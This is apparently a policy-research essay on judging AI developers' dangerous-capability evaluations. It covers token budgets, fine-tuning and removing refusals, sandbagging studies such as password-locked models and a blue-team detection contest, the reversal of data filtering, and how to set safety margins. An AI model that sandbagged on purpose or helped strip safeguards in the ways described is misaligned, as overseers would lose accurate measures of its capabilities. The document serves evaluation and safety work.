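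Extrapolating from smaller token budgets can overestimate or underestimate how a model will perform at larger ones. If a model scores 10% at 2.5 million tokens, 15% at 5 million and 20% at 10 million, a steady gain per doubling predicts 35% at 80 million. That could be too high, because *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which followed agents from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on four benchmarks, found that the gains shrank at the largest budgets. On a hard task, the prediction can be too low. A developer that capped runs of The Last Ones at 10 million tokens and counted only completed attacks would have recorded zero at every budget, and might have predicted zero at 100 million. Counting how many of the 32 steps the model completed would give some warning of this error. AISI is developing ways to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones, but still lists this as an open question.

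An extrapolation is therefore most useful as a reason to test further. If its plausible range includes the capability threshold, the developer should do some longer runs or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

### Where a developer can reasonably stop

Developers are right that test budgets need a limit. If each doubling of the budget adds 5 percentage points, raising a score from 30% to 80% takes ten doublings, which increases the cost of a run from $10 to about $10,000. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing attempts and turns until the score stops improving, and showing that it has. This standard is too strict for hacking tests on which none of ten models' scores had levelled off at 50 million tokens. A fairer rule lets the developer stop when the score levels off or when the developer has spent as much as the reference attacker would, whichever comes first.

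AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget at which cost per success is lowest, since beyond it the model increasingly wastes tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. That budget is sensible for planning a test but too low as a limit for a safety case, because an attacker determined to get into one particular network will keep paying well past it.

Cost is a weak reason to limit attempts at shorter tasks. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 challenges would cost about $3,550. Cost is a better reason to limit attempts on simulated networks, where ten runs could cost $30,000 to $50,000 for a single version of a model. A developer can reasonably reserve the longest runs for the final version and the hardest tasks. Older tests also deserve some leniency. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the blogger joelbkr criticises tests that give AI systems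 much less time than people, but accepts that one such limit may have been reasonable in April 2025.

A developer can find out whether its cap was too low without repeating the test at every budget. It can record how much the model had spent when it solved each task, then count how many tasks the model would have solved with less. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) plots hacking success against cost this way. The developer's own logs therefore already contain most of the curve. If success was still rising steeply at the cap, and an outsider then crossed the warning line for a few hundred dollars, the developer would find it very hard to show that its effort was reasonable.

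## Judging fine-tuned and safeguard-free versions of the model

A better scaffold or a larger budget leaves the model unchanged, but outsiders who train it further can change both which tasks it refuses and which it is able to do. Whether their result counts against the developer depends largely on who else could make the same change, and therefore on who has the weights.

### Three ways to change a model

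Removing refusals makes a model attempt tasks it would otherwise decline, without teaching it anything. Training a model on the dangerous task itself, for instance on a few hundred hacking challenges, may teach it new skills or only bring out skills it already had. Some developers keep hazardous material, such as papers on dangerous pathogens, out of a model's training data, but someone else can undo this filtering by training the model on that material later.

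| Who | Removing refusals | Training on the task | Restoring filtered knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Easy | Feasible for any of its models | Feasible, since it knows what it removed |
| A customer who can only send requests | Jailbreaks have part of the same effect | Impossible | Can only put documents in a request or let the model search for them |
| A customer of a fine-tuning service | Possible if the service fails to block it | Possible within the service's limits | Possible in small amounts |
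| Anyone with open weights, or a thief with stolen ones | Cheap | Possible with data, skill and computing | Possible, but usually the most expensive |

A developer should test a safeguard-free version of every model that might be dangerous, because even ordinary customers can get round some refusals. Before it opens a fine-tuning service or publishes the weights, it should also test the effect of training the model on the task. If it neither offers fine-tuning nor publishes the weights, only someone who stole them could train the model this way. In that case, the developer was obliged to run the fine-tuning test only if its framework covered theft, as version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did, or if theft was a realistic prospect. The test should assume an attacker more skilled than a novice, because anyone who can steal the weights of a leading model can probably fine-tune it too.

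With open weights, all three changes are possible from the day the model is released. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that testing should therefore cover a "reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning.

Critics often compare a jailbreak result with the wrong figure. Suppose a closed model scores 30% on a hacking test as released and 60% without safeguards, and an outsider with a jailbreak gets 55%. The outsider has shown that the safeguards are weak, but the developer had already measured the capability. If the developer had tested only the released version and reported 30%, the same jailbreak would be good evidence of under-elicitation.

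### Two arguments that a low score is real

A developer can argue that it prompted a safeguard-free version and the model still failed. This argument assumes that the training that removed the refusals also removed every other reason for the model to underperform. That is plausible for a general reluctance to cause harm, because the training includes harmful requests and the reluctance would show up there. It is less plausible for sandbagging, because a model that underperformed only on a few important tests would behave normally during the training, leaving nothing to correct.

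The developer therefore needs separate evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. The developer might show that the model can't work out how to sandbag convincingly, that its scores are in line with those of smaller models, or that it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones. None of this is conclusive, especially for skills that nobody knows how to predict. The training can also backfire. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that if training corrects only explicit refusals, a model may give subtly poor answers instead.

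A stronger argument is that the developer trained the model on the specific skill and it still failed. This needs three assumptions:

- A model that holds back on the test tasks would also hold back on the training tasks. This can fail if the developer has few training tasks, or if they differ from the ones that matter most.
- The training rewards the model's best work. This can fail if human experts write worse solutions than the model could, or can't tell a mediocre answer from an excellent one.
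- The training removes the behaviour it penalises. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, can only strengthen good attempts that the model actually makes, so a model that never tries its best strategy may never learn to use it.

Both arguments are about whether the model is hiding something. They don't establish that the developer's staff were as good at improving the model as an attacker would be. That depends on how the two teams compare in skill, data and computing power, so a developer could rule out sandbagging and still be worse than an attacker at improving the model.

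### Experiments on models trained to hide their abilities

Researchers can test these assumptions by building models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. The tasks were programming, mathematics, critiquing faulty code, and answering multiple-choice questions.

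On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one hidden subject usually recovered performance on others, even some with different passwords, but training on a subject where performance had never been hidden did little to recover the rest.

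Demonstrations from a weaker model were much less useful, and the locked model often stayed well below its true ability however many it received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Reinforcement learning often worked without any demonstrations if the locked model's answers were good enough to build on. But in mathematics, the locked model was imitating such a poor model that it rarely found a correct solution to learn from.

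These models are easier to study than models that sandbag naturally, and may be easier to unlock. A password is a simple switch, and the researchers had trained the models to do the hidden task well, which probably made the skill easier to bring back. In a small-scale test, models that learned to hide a skill from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it later, though the amount was still small.

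Later work, including *The Elicitation Game*, used models of the same type. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, ran the experiment as a contest. A red team prepared five versions of a Llama model, two of which hid abilities in certain tests. The other three did not hide abilities but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to identify the two sandbagging models.

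The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two of five right, which is still worse than guessing.

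The blue team was much better at recovering hidden performance than at identifying which models were hiding it. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagger. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team couldn't treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. Training against refusals did not restore the hidden performance, nor did fine-tuning on demonstrations from tests where the models had not held back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on examples from the test itself for now, but caution that ten models and one blue team are too few for reliable statistics.

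Cruder sandbagging may leave traces. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a small Llama model that mostly favoured one answer position when told to do badly on multiple-choice questions. Shuffling the options exposes this pattern, but a more capable model could spread its wrong answers the way real mistakes would fall.

These results make it hard for a developer to defend a low score by pointing out that a safeguard-free version also did badly. If the test has known answers, anyone who holds the weights can easily do a short fine-tuning run on a few of them. A developer that skipped this step in 2026, and then relied on the low score to stay below a threshold, left out a check that researchers had recommended a year earlier. The defense is stronger for tasks where nobody can write a good demonstration, such as a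 research project that no human has completed.

### Whether the training revealed the skill or taught it

When outsiders fine-tune a model and its score jumps, they may have revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a fair test of whether it can translate French, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the skill.

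The amount of training helps a reviewer judge whether a model already had a skill or learned it from the training data. Five examples can hardly teach a model to exploit software, so a large gain from five examples suggests that the skill was already there. After 50,000 examples, the reviewer needs further tests, such as training a weaker model on the same data. If the weaker model improves as much, the data probably supplied most of the skill. The reviewer should also check that the training data contained no solutions to the test tasks.

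Whether fine-tuning taught the model a skill or uncovered one it already had hardly matters for deciding if the model crosses a threshold, since an attacker who can do either is equally dangerous. The distinction matters more for judging the developer. If a skill appears after fine-tuning on five examples, the developer's own staff could easily have found it. A good prompt may also bring it out, so the skill is relevant even if the public will never be able to fine-tune the model.

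### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

The most thorough published test of this kind is of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They criticise earlier open releases for reporting only how often the released model refused, because determined attackers would change the model first.

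The team assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, strong training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. It used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, which few attackers could match, to make one version that almost never refused requests and others trained for each field. It compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold.

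The training made a large difference in biology. On a test of long written answers about the stages of a biological attack, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. It still scored below the 54% expert baseline on ProtocolQA, despite training aimed at that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on a test of hands-on knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four more tests run by SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than a rival open model, DeepSeek R1, with web browsing.

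The training barely improved the model's hacking. The team trained the model on 264 challenges and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. Its score on that test rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance. The model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. No other method added more than four points. The team estimated from the model's results over repeated attempts that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones.

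The biology result is the more convincing of the two. Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. The original model never refused on the hacking tests, so there was less to gain there. But the reasons listed for its hacking failures include misjudged time limits, badly formatted commands and giving up too early. Under METR's elicitation guidelines, several of these would count as spurious failures, which a better scaffold might fix. Wallace and colleagues admit that their scaffolds were basic and that published designs with several cooperating agents had done better. An outsider who doubled the hacking score with one of those designs would have found a weakness that OpenAI already knew about.

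OpenAI also tested other developers' models only as released, without fine-tuning them. This understates what attackers could do with those models, and so overstates how much danger gpt-oss added to what was already available. The claim that it added little is therefore cautious in this respect.

### What METR checked in the gpt-oss study

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the method before the release. METR (2025) worked from an early draft, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 suggestions, six of them urgent. Among other things, it asked for more training data resembling ProtocolQA, results at larger inference budgets, and refusal rates before and after training.

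OpenAI counted nine of the 17 suggestions as adopted, while METR counted eight in its table. METR found that OpenAI had fully addressed all but one of the six urgent suggestions, a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology, but it didn't share them or explain the reasoning behind them.

This omission makes outside results hard to judge. ProtocolQA was important because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests OpenAI used. If an outsider fine-tuned gpt-oss to 60% on ProtocolQA, one of the main reasons for placing it below High would no longer hold. OpenAI could still say its decision was holistic, and that both o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss also fell short of experts on a newer troubleshooting test. Without the thresholds, nobody outside the company could show that this answer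 was wrong.

METR also noted as a limitation that OpenAI had not asked it to consider better-funded groups, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. A criminal could download that version for free. So the reference attacker's budget may be the wrong limit for open weights, because other people may pay for the improvement. A developer can't be expected to foresee every later version, but it could easily foresee that someone would retrain an open model for biology or security work.

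The study is good evidence of care, particularly in biology. METR's review adds some support, though METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for what it published. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison with the confidential draft, but it reports that its conclusions did not change.

### What data filtering achieved

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several general biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. After they removed refusals from both models, the two did about equally well in biology.

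OpenAI concluded that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. That is reasonable for general biology, but the comparison doesn't show what would happen if someone restored the specific hazardous documents that the filter removed. Wallace and colleagues list this as a possible source of further gains but did not test it. A much higher score achieved this way would go beyond OpenAI's experiment without contradicting its measurements.

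The Chinese company Moonshot provides a more direct comparison. In October, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had removed hacking data before publishing the model's weights. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software during training. It traced this to security material in the later training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

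Moonshot then tested the released model and a version trained without the filtering. Each was given source code and a short hint, and had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Within three attempts per task, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the unfiltered version gained 57.5 points and the released model gained 48. Most of the skill seems to have come from learning to program well, an ability Moonshot did not want to remove.

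Even the 9.5-point loss may be smaller than it looks. If every task were equally hard, the released model would need only five attempts to match the unfiltered version's result in three. The percentages would also fit a test of 21 tasks in which the unfiltered version solved 19 and the released model solved 17, though they fit larger tests too. On a test that small, a difference of two tasks could easily be chance.

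### What a fine-tuned Kimi would and would not refute

If an outsider trained the released Kimi K3.1 Pro on public security data and it scored 90% on Moonshot's test, that would not show that Moonshot had tested carelessly or misreported the model. Moonshot's 81% describes the version it released, and it had already published 90.5% for a version trained on unfiltered data. The outsider's result would still be useful, because it would show that the filtering can be reversed and roughly how much effort that takes. A score of 97% would be more troubling, because it would mean that Moonshot's result for the unfiltered version had understated the worst case.

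Maier's account of the announcement mentions no attempt by Moonshot to train the skill back into the filtered model. The unfiltered version is a partial substitute for that test. It shows what the model can do when trained on the data Moonshot removed, but an attacker might choose better data or train for longer.

Moonshot's main justification is more open to challenge. The company said that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking capability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Anyone can modify open weights, so this justification means little unless it also holds for modified versions of the model. An outsider could refute it by showing that a fine-tuned K3.1 Pro beats those closed models on the same tasks, provided the closed models also had good scaffolds and no interfering safeguards.

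Outside testing has since cast doubt on Moonshot's claim, even for the model as released. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. The two did about equally well, and neither completed the hardest network. On these tests, K3.1 Pro had caught up with a closed model about four months older, although Moonshot had described it as behind such models. Moonshot's comparison used an internal benchmark, as Maier notes, so both results may be accurate. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as released, at about $42 per successful run. Kimi refused nothing, so removing refusals would probably not have changed its result, though further training might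 have.

A capability can still be large after filtering reduces it. Even if the filtering worked exactly as Moonshot reported, the released model could still match a leading closed model from a few months earlier.

An outsider who wants to test the filtering can't repeat Moonshot's experiment, because the benchmark is internal. The best alternative is to run the released and fine-tuned models on the same new tasks. The training data must exclude write-ups of the flaws in those tasks. This is hard to ensure with recently disclosed flaws, because researchers often publish working attacks on them.

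### Verdicts for closed weights

If a developer keeps its model's weights private and offers no fine-tuning, an outsider's jailbreak is evidence of weak elicitation only when the result clearly beats the developer's own score for the model without safeguards. If the developer has no such score for a dangerous capability, it tested too weakly, because it had the weights needed to run that test and could expect some users to get past the refusals.

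An evaluator whom the developer allows to fine-tune the model may discover much more than prompting did, but ordinary misusers lack that access and can't repeat the work. The result is useful for assessing what could happen if the model were stolen, or for deciding whether to offer fine-tuning later. It counts against the developer's original test only if fine-tuning on a handful of examples was enough to produce it, or if the developer had promised to fine-tune the model and didn't.

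A developer that sells fine-tuning should have tried roughly the training its customers can do within the service's limits on data and training time. It may respond that the service blocks dangerous training. That is a fair defence if it tested the blocking, but the defence fails if an outsider gets past the blocking with an ordinary account, and the outsider has then also shown what the trained model can do. The developer is harder to blame if the outsider needed months of specialist work to disguise the data.

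### Verdicts for open weights

A developer has no good excuse for testing only the refusing version of an open model. People have published versions of many open models with the refusals removed, so even a novice may be able to download one. If a developer reports a low score because its model refused, that score is almost no evidence of what the model will do when other people use it.

The developer should also have trained the model on the dangerous task, or used results from a comparable model to show that such training would not bring the model near a threshold. An outsider who beats the developer's fine-tuned result using public data and less money has strong evidence of weak elicitation. The evidence is weaker if the outsider spent ten times as much as the reference attacker could. Even then, the developer should be able to explain why it didn't expect a company or university to pay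 for the same training and publish the result.

The developer needs to separately test restoring filtered knowledge only if its conclusion depends on the filtering. If the model would be below the threshold even with the hazardous data, nobody has to prove that the filter is irreversible. If the developer says that the model is safe to release *because* it removed the data, it should have tried to put the data back, and an outsider who does so with few resources has refuted its safety argument.

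Smaller developers may not have a million dollars for this, but they don't need to copy the whole gpt-oss study, in which the largest biology gains came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Those two steps and a short fine-tuning run on a few worked examples would cost far less, and they are a reasonable minimum for any open model strong enough to raise the question. A developer that can't afford that can ask a government institute or another outside evaluator to do it before it releases the weights, because it can't take them back.

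## Judging gains found after release and the margin the developer owed

A developer tests a model in January. In April somebody invents a better way of running hacking agents, and in June an outside team uses it to beat the developer's score by 20 points. Nobody could have used that technique in January, so the result can't show that the developer tested carelessly. It may show that the developer left too small a safety margin, which is the gap between a measured result and a threshold that allows for measurement error and later gains.

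A developer can test its model well but leave too small a margin, or test carelessly but leave enough. It may test well and then release the model one point below the threshold, where the next routine improvement in elicitation will carry it over. Or it may carelessly overlook a free scaffold worth eight points and still be right to judge the model safe, because it had left a margin of 20 points. To prove careless testing, a critic needs evidence about the techniques available on the day of the test, whereas proving that the margin was too small requires showing how much progress a competent forecaster would have expected before the next test. Every large developer knows that elicitation keeps improving, even if it can't say which technique will come next, so it can't easily claim the defence a manufacturer may have when nobody could have discovered a danger.

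### How frameworks allow for later gains

Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer and a new round of tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the buffer because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large it should be. It also lengthened the interval to six months because it found that the three-month schedule led its teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. A large jump in capability, defined as a fourfold rise in "effective compute", could bring the next test forward. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

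Forecasts replaced the buffer. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to estimate informally how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve, and how the model would do on the same tasks at the next round of tests. It counted the six months by the calendar because it had no better measure of how much techniques had improved. It also said it aimed to make the forecasts reliable enough for judgements about risk, which implies that they weren't yet.

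Those forecasts matter when judging a model released under version 2.2, because Anthropic had to show only that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances". If the company's own expectations decided what counted as surprising, a developer that forecast poorly could excuse more missed advances than one that forecast well. A fairer reading is that an advance was surprising if a competent forecaster with the same information would not have expected it.

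Version 3.4 requires neither a buffer nor a forecast of elicitation gains. Anthropic instead relies on publishing a new Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so if a technique appears just after that date, seven months could pass before Anthropic publishes an analysis of it. Anthropic also promises separate analyses for much more capable models, but these don't cover better ways of using an old model.

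Google ties its margin to the date of the next test. For each critical capability level, it sets an "alert threshold" to warn that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. If progress suggests that the safety buffer is no longer adequate, Google may test more often or adjust the threshold. It may also update the threshold after a model sets off the alert, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. Raising the threshold is sensible when the alert was too sensitive, but each increase shrinks the buffer, and the framework gives no numbers that would let an outsider detect this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored almost identical earlier wording 25% for its treatment of later enhancements, and recommended disclosing the forecasts behind the buffer.

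OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold. It also promises to allow for the fact that one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound, but it does not specify how large the allowance will be or how often it will retest. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the whole point of an evaluation is to find an upper bound. The objection is right, because a developer that knows only that its model can do *at least* this much cannot rule out greater capabilities until it adds an allowance for what it missed and for what others will discover.

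Outsiders can't easily see that allowance. OpenAI's warning line on ProtocolQA, the test of repairing faulty laboratory procedures, is 54%, which is also the expert baseline. That line may still leave a large allowance, because a model that matches experts on a written test could be far from able to guide a novice through real laboratory work. But the framework doesn't specify how large the allowance should be.

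The clearest duty to keep a margin is in the European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under Measure 4.1, signatories must apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for capability gains after the assessment, under-elicitation, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Measure 7.2 requires signatories to give the regulator details of the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. The Code sets no figure, so a signatory could comply with a small margin if it could justify one.

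At least one signatory, xAI, has adopted similar language. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' frameworks, quotes an earlier xAI criterion that required a dishonesty rate below one in two on a single benchmark, and a later one "incorporating a margin of security" for each risk. Critics can ask xAI about that margin, but the quoted wording doesn't give a number they can check.

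Another weakness of most frameworks is that a better scaffold for an existing model may not prompt a new test. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that developers already test with strong scaffolds, but that training events, such as the end of a training run, largely determine when they test again. The Code partly addresses this gap, since the passage of time, more computing power at run time or new tools can trigger the lighter checks it requires throughout a model's life.

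### What two early studies measured

In 2024, METR published a study that tried to measure how much a finished model can gain. METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions with web access. In a simple scaffold, the raw model solved about 5%. The version that OpenAI had trained further and released in June 2023 solved about 30%. METR put the gain from OpenAI's work at 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

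METR then tried to improve on the June version. It rewrote the prompts, added tools, and had the model propose eight actions at each step so that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, could pick the best. The score rose by only 8 points, to 38%, which was not statistically significant. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval for the gain of about zero to 16 points. The scaffolds represented roughly a year of METR's progress, so the central estimate is about two thirds of a point per month.

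METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to increase a model's ability dramatically once somebody has competently trained it to act as an agent. That would justify a fairly thin margin for a well-tested model. But METR also gave good reasons why 8 points might be too low. It could not train the model with full access to the weights, it left out several obvious techniques, and few of its tasks involved dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for easy improvements.

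Many techniques can't be compared directly because each paper tests its own on a different benchmark. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the results on a common scale, the "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a similar model would need an estimated C′ of training computing to reach the same score without it, the gain is C′ ÷ C.

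In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, a small model produced 100 answers to each mathematics problem and a trained checker chose among them. This combination beat a larger model that had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 26. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some above 20. A few estimates were far higher but are hard to trust. One, of 1.2 million on a mathematics test, came from a simple formula, and they thought some of the formula's results seemed implausibly high. Another, above 3,900 for training a model to follow instructions, came from ratings of the quality the training had targeted, and the same training brought no gain on many other tests. Adding such techniques usually took less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, though some made the model need 100 or more times as much computing to run.

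A gain of 5 raises a score as much as five times the training computing would, but it doesn't multiply the score by five. On another mathematics test, Davidson and colleagues found that 200 times as much training computing added 20 points. If scores rise with the logarithm of computing, a gain of 5 is worth 20 × ln 5 ÷ ln 200, or about 6 points, on that test. It could be worth much more on a test where scores rise steeply with computing.

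The survey is useful mainly as a warning that cheap techniques can matter a lot. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They relied on published results, and people who invent a technique tend to report the benchmarks where it does best. The measure also fails for agents, because a model without tools can't attempt a network attack at all, however much computing went into its training. It is therefore least useful for hacking tests, even though developers need a margin there more than anywhere else.

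### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that techniques applied after the main training run improve efficiency threefold each year. Over six months, that is a gain of √3, or about 1.7 times, which would add only 2 points on the mathematics test above. But gains can also come in sudden jumps, which an average doesn't show. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gave a central estimate of about a tenfold gain from training models to reason at length before they answer, with a range from 1 to 100 times. At Anthropic's average rate, a tenfold gain would take slightly more than two years.

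Epoch AI calls its estimate highly uncertain. It had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, and about half the gain in its Claude comparison came from letting the model think for longer rather than from training. Mathematics scores rose a lot, while about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. A developer should therefore expect larger gains in hacking, where a program can check whether an attack worked, than in skills that are hard to grade.

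Broader figures for algorithmic progress are easy to misuse here because they measure how little compute developers need to train *new* models to a given level, while a margin for a released model has to cover what people will get out of that same model. The figures also differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates of around three- or fourfold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60-fold.

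The most relevant recent evidence on hacking comes from AISI, where two weeks of work on a scaffold raised scores by nearly 10 points, more than METR got from about a year's progress on GPT-4. Larger token budgets also raise scores, by about 5 points per doubling in AISI's illustration. If the price of running a model halves before the next test, an attacker with the same money can double the token budget, which would use up about 5 points of the margin without any new technique.

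A developer can produce a better estimate for its own models than any of these. It can take a model it released a year ago, rerun the original dangerous-capability tests with today's best public techniques, and divide the improvement by 12 to get a monthly rate. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proposes a related experiment that keeps the model fixed and tests it with increasingly capable scaffolds, from no tools to an agent that writes and keeps its own tools. At each step, solving tasks the model could not solve before matters more than solving the same tasks sooner.

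### A worked margin

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a hacking test with 200 tasks and has concluded that a model scoring 60% would have reached the capability threshold. It wants an alert level low enough that a model scoring below it today has only about a 5% chance of reaching 60% before the next test. It makes these assumptions:

- its own testers probably missed about 4 points, with a standard deviation of 2;
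- the best public elicitation will add 1 point per month, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points per month;
- sampling error on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points.

For a retest in *m* months, the margin is

4 + *m* + 1.645 × √(3.5² + 2² + (0.75*m*)²)

The first two terms are the expected improvement. The last is the allowance for error, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves a 5% chance of a higher result if the errors follow a bell curve. The error from uncertainty about the monthly gain grows in proportion to *m* because a wrong rate adds the same error every month.

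| Months to the next test | Expected improvement | Allowance for error | Margin | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 points | 7.6 points | 14.6 points | 45% |
| 6 | 10 points | 9.9 points | 19.9 points | 40% |
| 12 | 16 points | 16.2 points | 32.2 points | 28% |

The model scores 36%. The developer can release it without the stronger safeguards and test again in six months, but it can't wait a year. If the model had scored 42%, the developer would have had to test again in three months.

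A developer that tests often can keep a smaller margin only if the tests stay good. Suppose a three-month schedule makes staff hurry and miss 10 points instead of 4. The margin then rises to 20.6 points and the alert level falls to 39%, slightly lower than with a careful test every six months. This supports Anthropic's reason for giving up its three-month schedule, provided it used the extra time to test more thoroughly.

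In the fifth month, an outside team reaches 52% on the same tasks with a new technique that the reference attacker could also use. The 16-point gain is within the margin the developer had allowed, so its decision still stands. A score of 58% would have exceeded the margin without reaching the threshold, because the model started 4 points below the alert level.

Now suppose the team reaches 64%. The model has gained 28 points, 8 more than the margin allowed, and has crossed the threshold. A reviewer should then check the developer's assumptions. If the developer's last three models each gained about 2.5 points a month after release, its forecast of 1 point a month was far too low. At 2.5 points a month, the six-month margin should have been 29 points and the alert level 31%. The developer's margin was therefore too small, however good its January test was. At 36%, the model needed stronger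 safeguards or an earlier retest. A retest after three months would have been enough, because the alert level for that interval would have been 41%.

If earlier models had really gained about 1 point a month, the 64% may be the one case in 20 that the developer had accepted. A critic can argue that 5% is too much risk for a capability that might help someone kill thousands of people. A cautious developer might choose 1%, which would raise the six-month margin to about 24 points. But that argument is about how much risk to accept, and it doesn't show that the developer's forecast was bad.

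The reviewer should also check when the technique became available. If it was public before January, the developer's testers missed much more than 4 points. The complaint is then about the test, and the forecast of later progress may have been sound.

### Hindsight

Once a technique has worked, it is easy to find the papers that led to it and conclude that anyone could have predicted it. The best protection against this hindsight is a forecast that the developer wrote and dated before release. If there isn't one, a reviewer can give two or three specialists only what was public in January and ask each to estimate the monthly gain, with a range. The reviewer should tell them the outside result only afterwards, because people who already know that the model reached 64% will find it very hard to set that aside.

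The specialists should also look for ideas that seemed equally promising in January and came to nothing. If ten ideas looked equally promising and only one produced the gain, the developer could not have known which to try, but it could have expected that something would work. It is unfair to treat the successful idea as obvious in hindsight. The margin still has to cover the total gain from whatever succeeds, and anybody could have used past totals as evidence of how large that gain might be.

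### Jumps that no trend predicts

The history of AI suggests that very large gains are a real possibility, although a bell curve makes them look almost impossible. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how much discoveries at leading companies multiply the value of their computing. He wrote that small gains of about 1.2 times are frequent, medium gains of about 2 times come up sometimes, and very large gains of about 10 times appear "every once in a while". A developer that based its margin on a few quiet months would therefore leave out the large gains.

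Developers can reply that a margin wide enough for a tenfold gain would put nearly every strong model above its alert level, so the test would no longer distinguish models that need extra safeguards now from models that don't. They can add that outsiders can't apply every discovery to a released model. Training a model to reason, for example, takes access to the weights and perhaps up to a fifth as much computing as the original training, so nobody outside the developer could have done it to a closed model.

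This reply is fairly strong for closed models and weak for open ones. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers may need a smaller margin if they monitor how people use a model and can restrict risky uses. A company that runs the model on its own servers can reassess it when a new technique appears and tighten access within days, so it can reasonably keep a margin that covers only ordinary progress and plan to respond to anything larger. A company that publishes the weights can't tighten access later, so its margin has to last for as long as people use the model, however often the company retests it.

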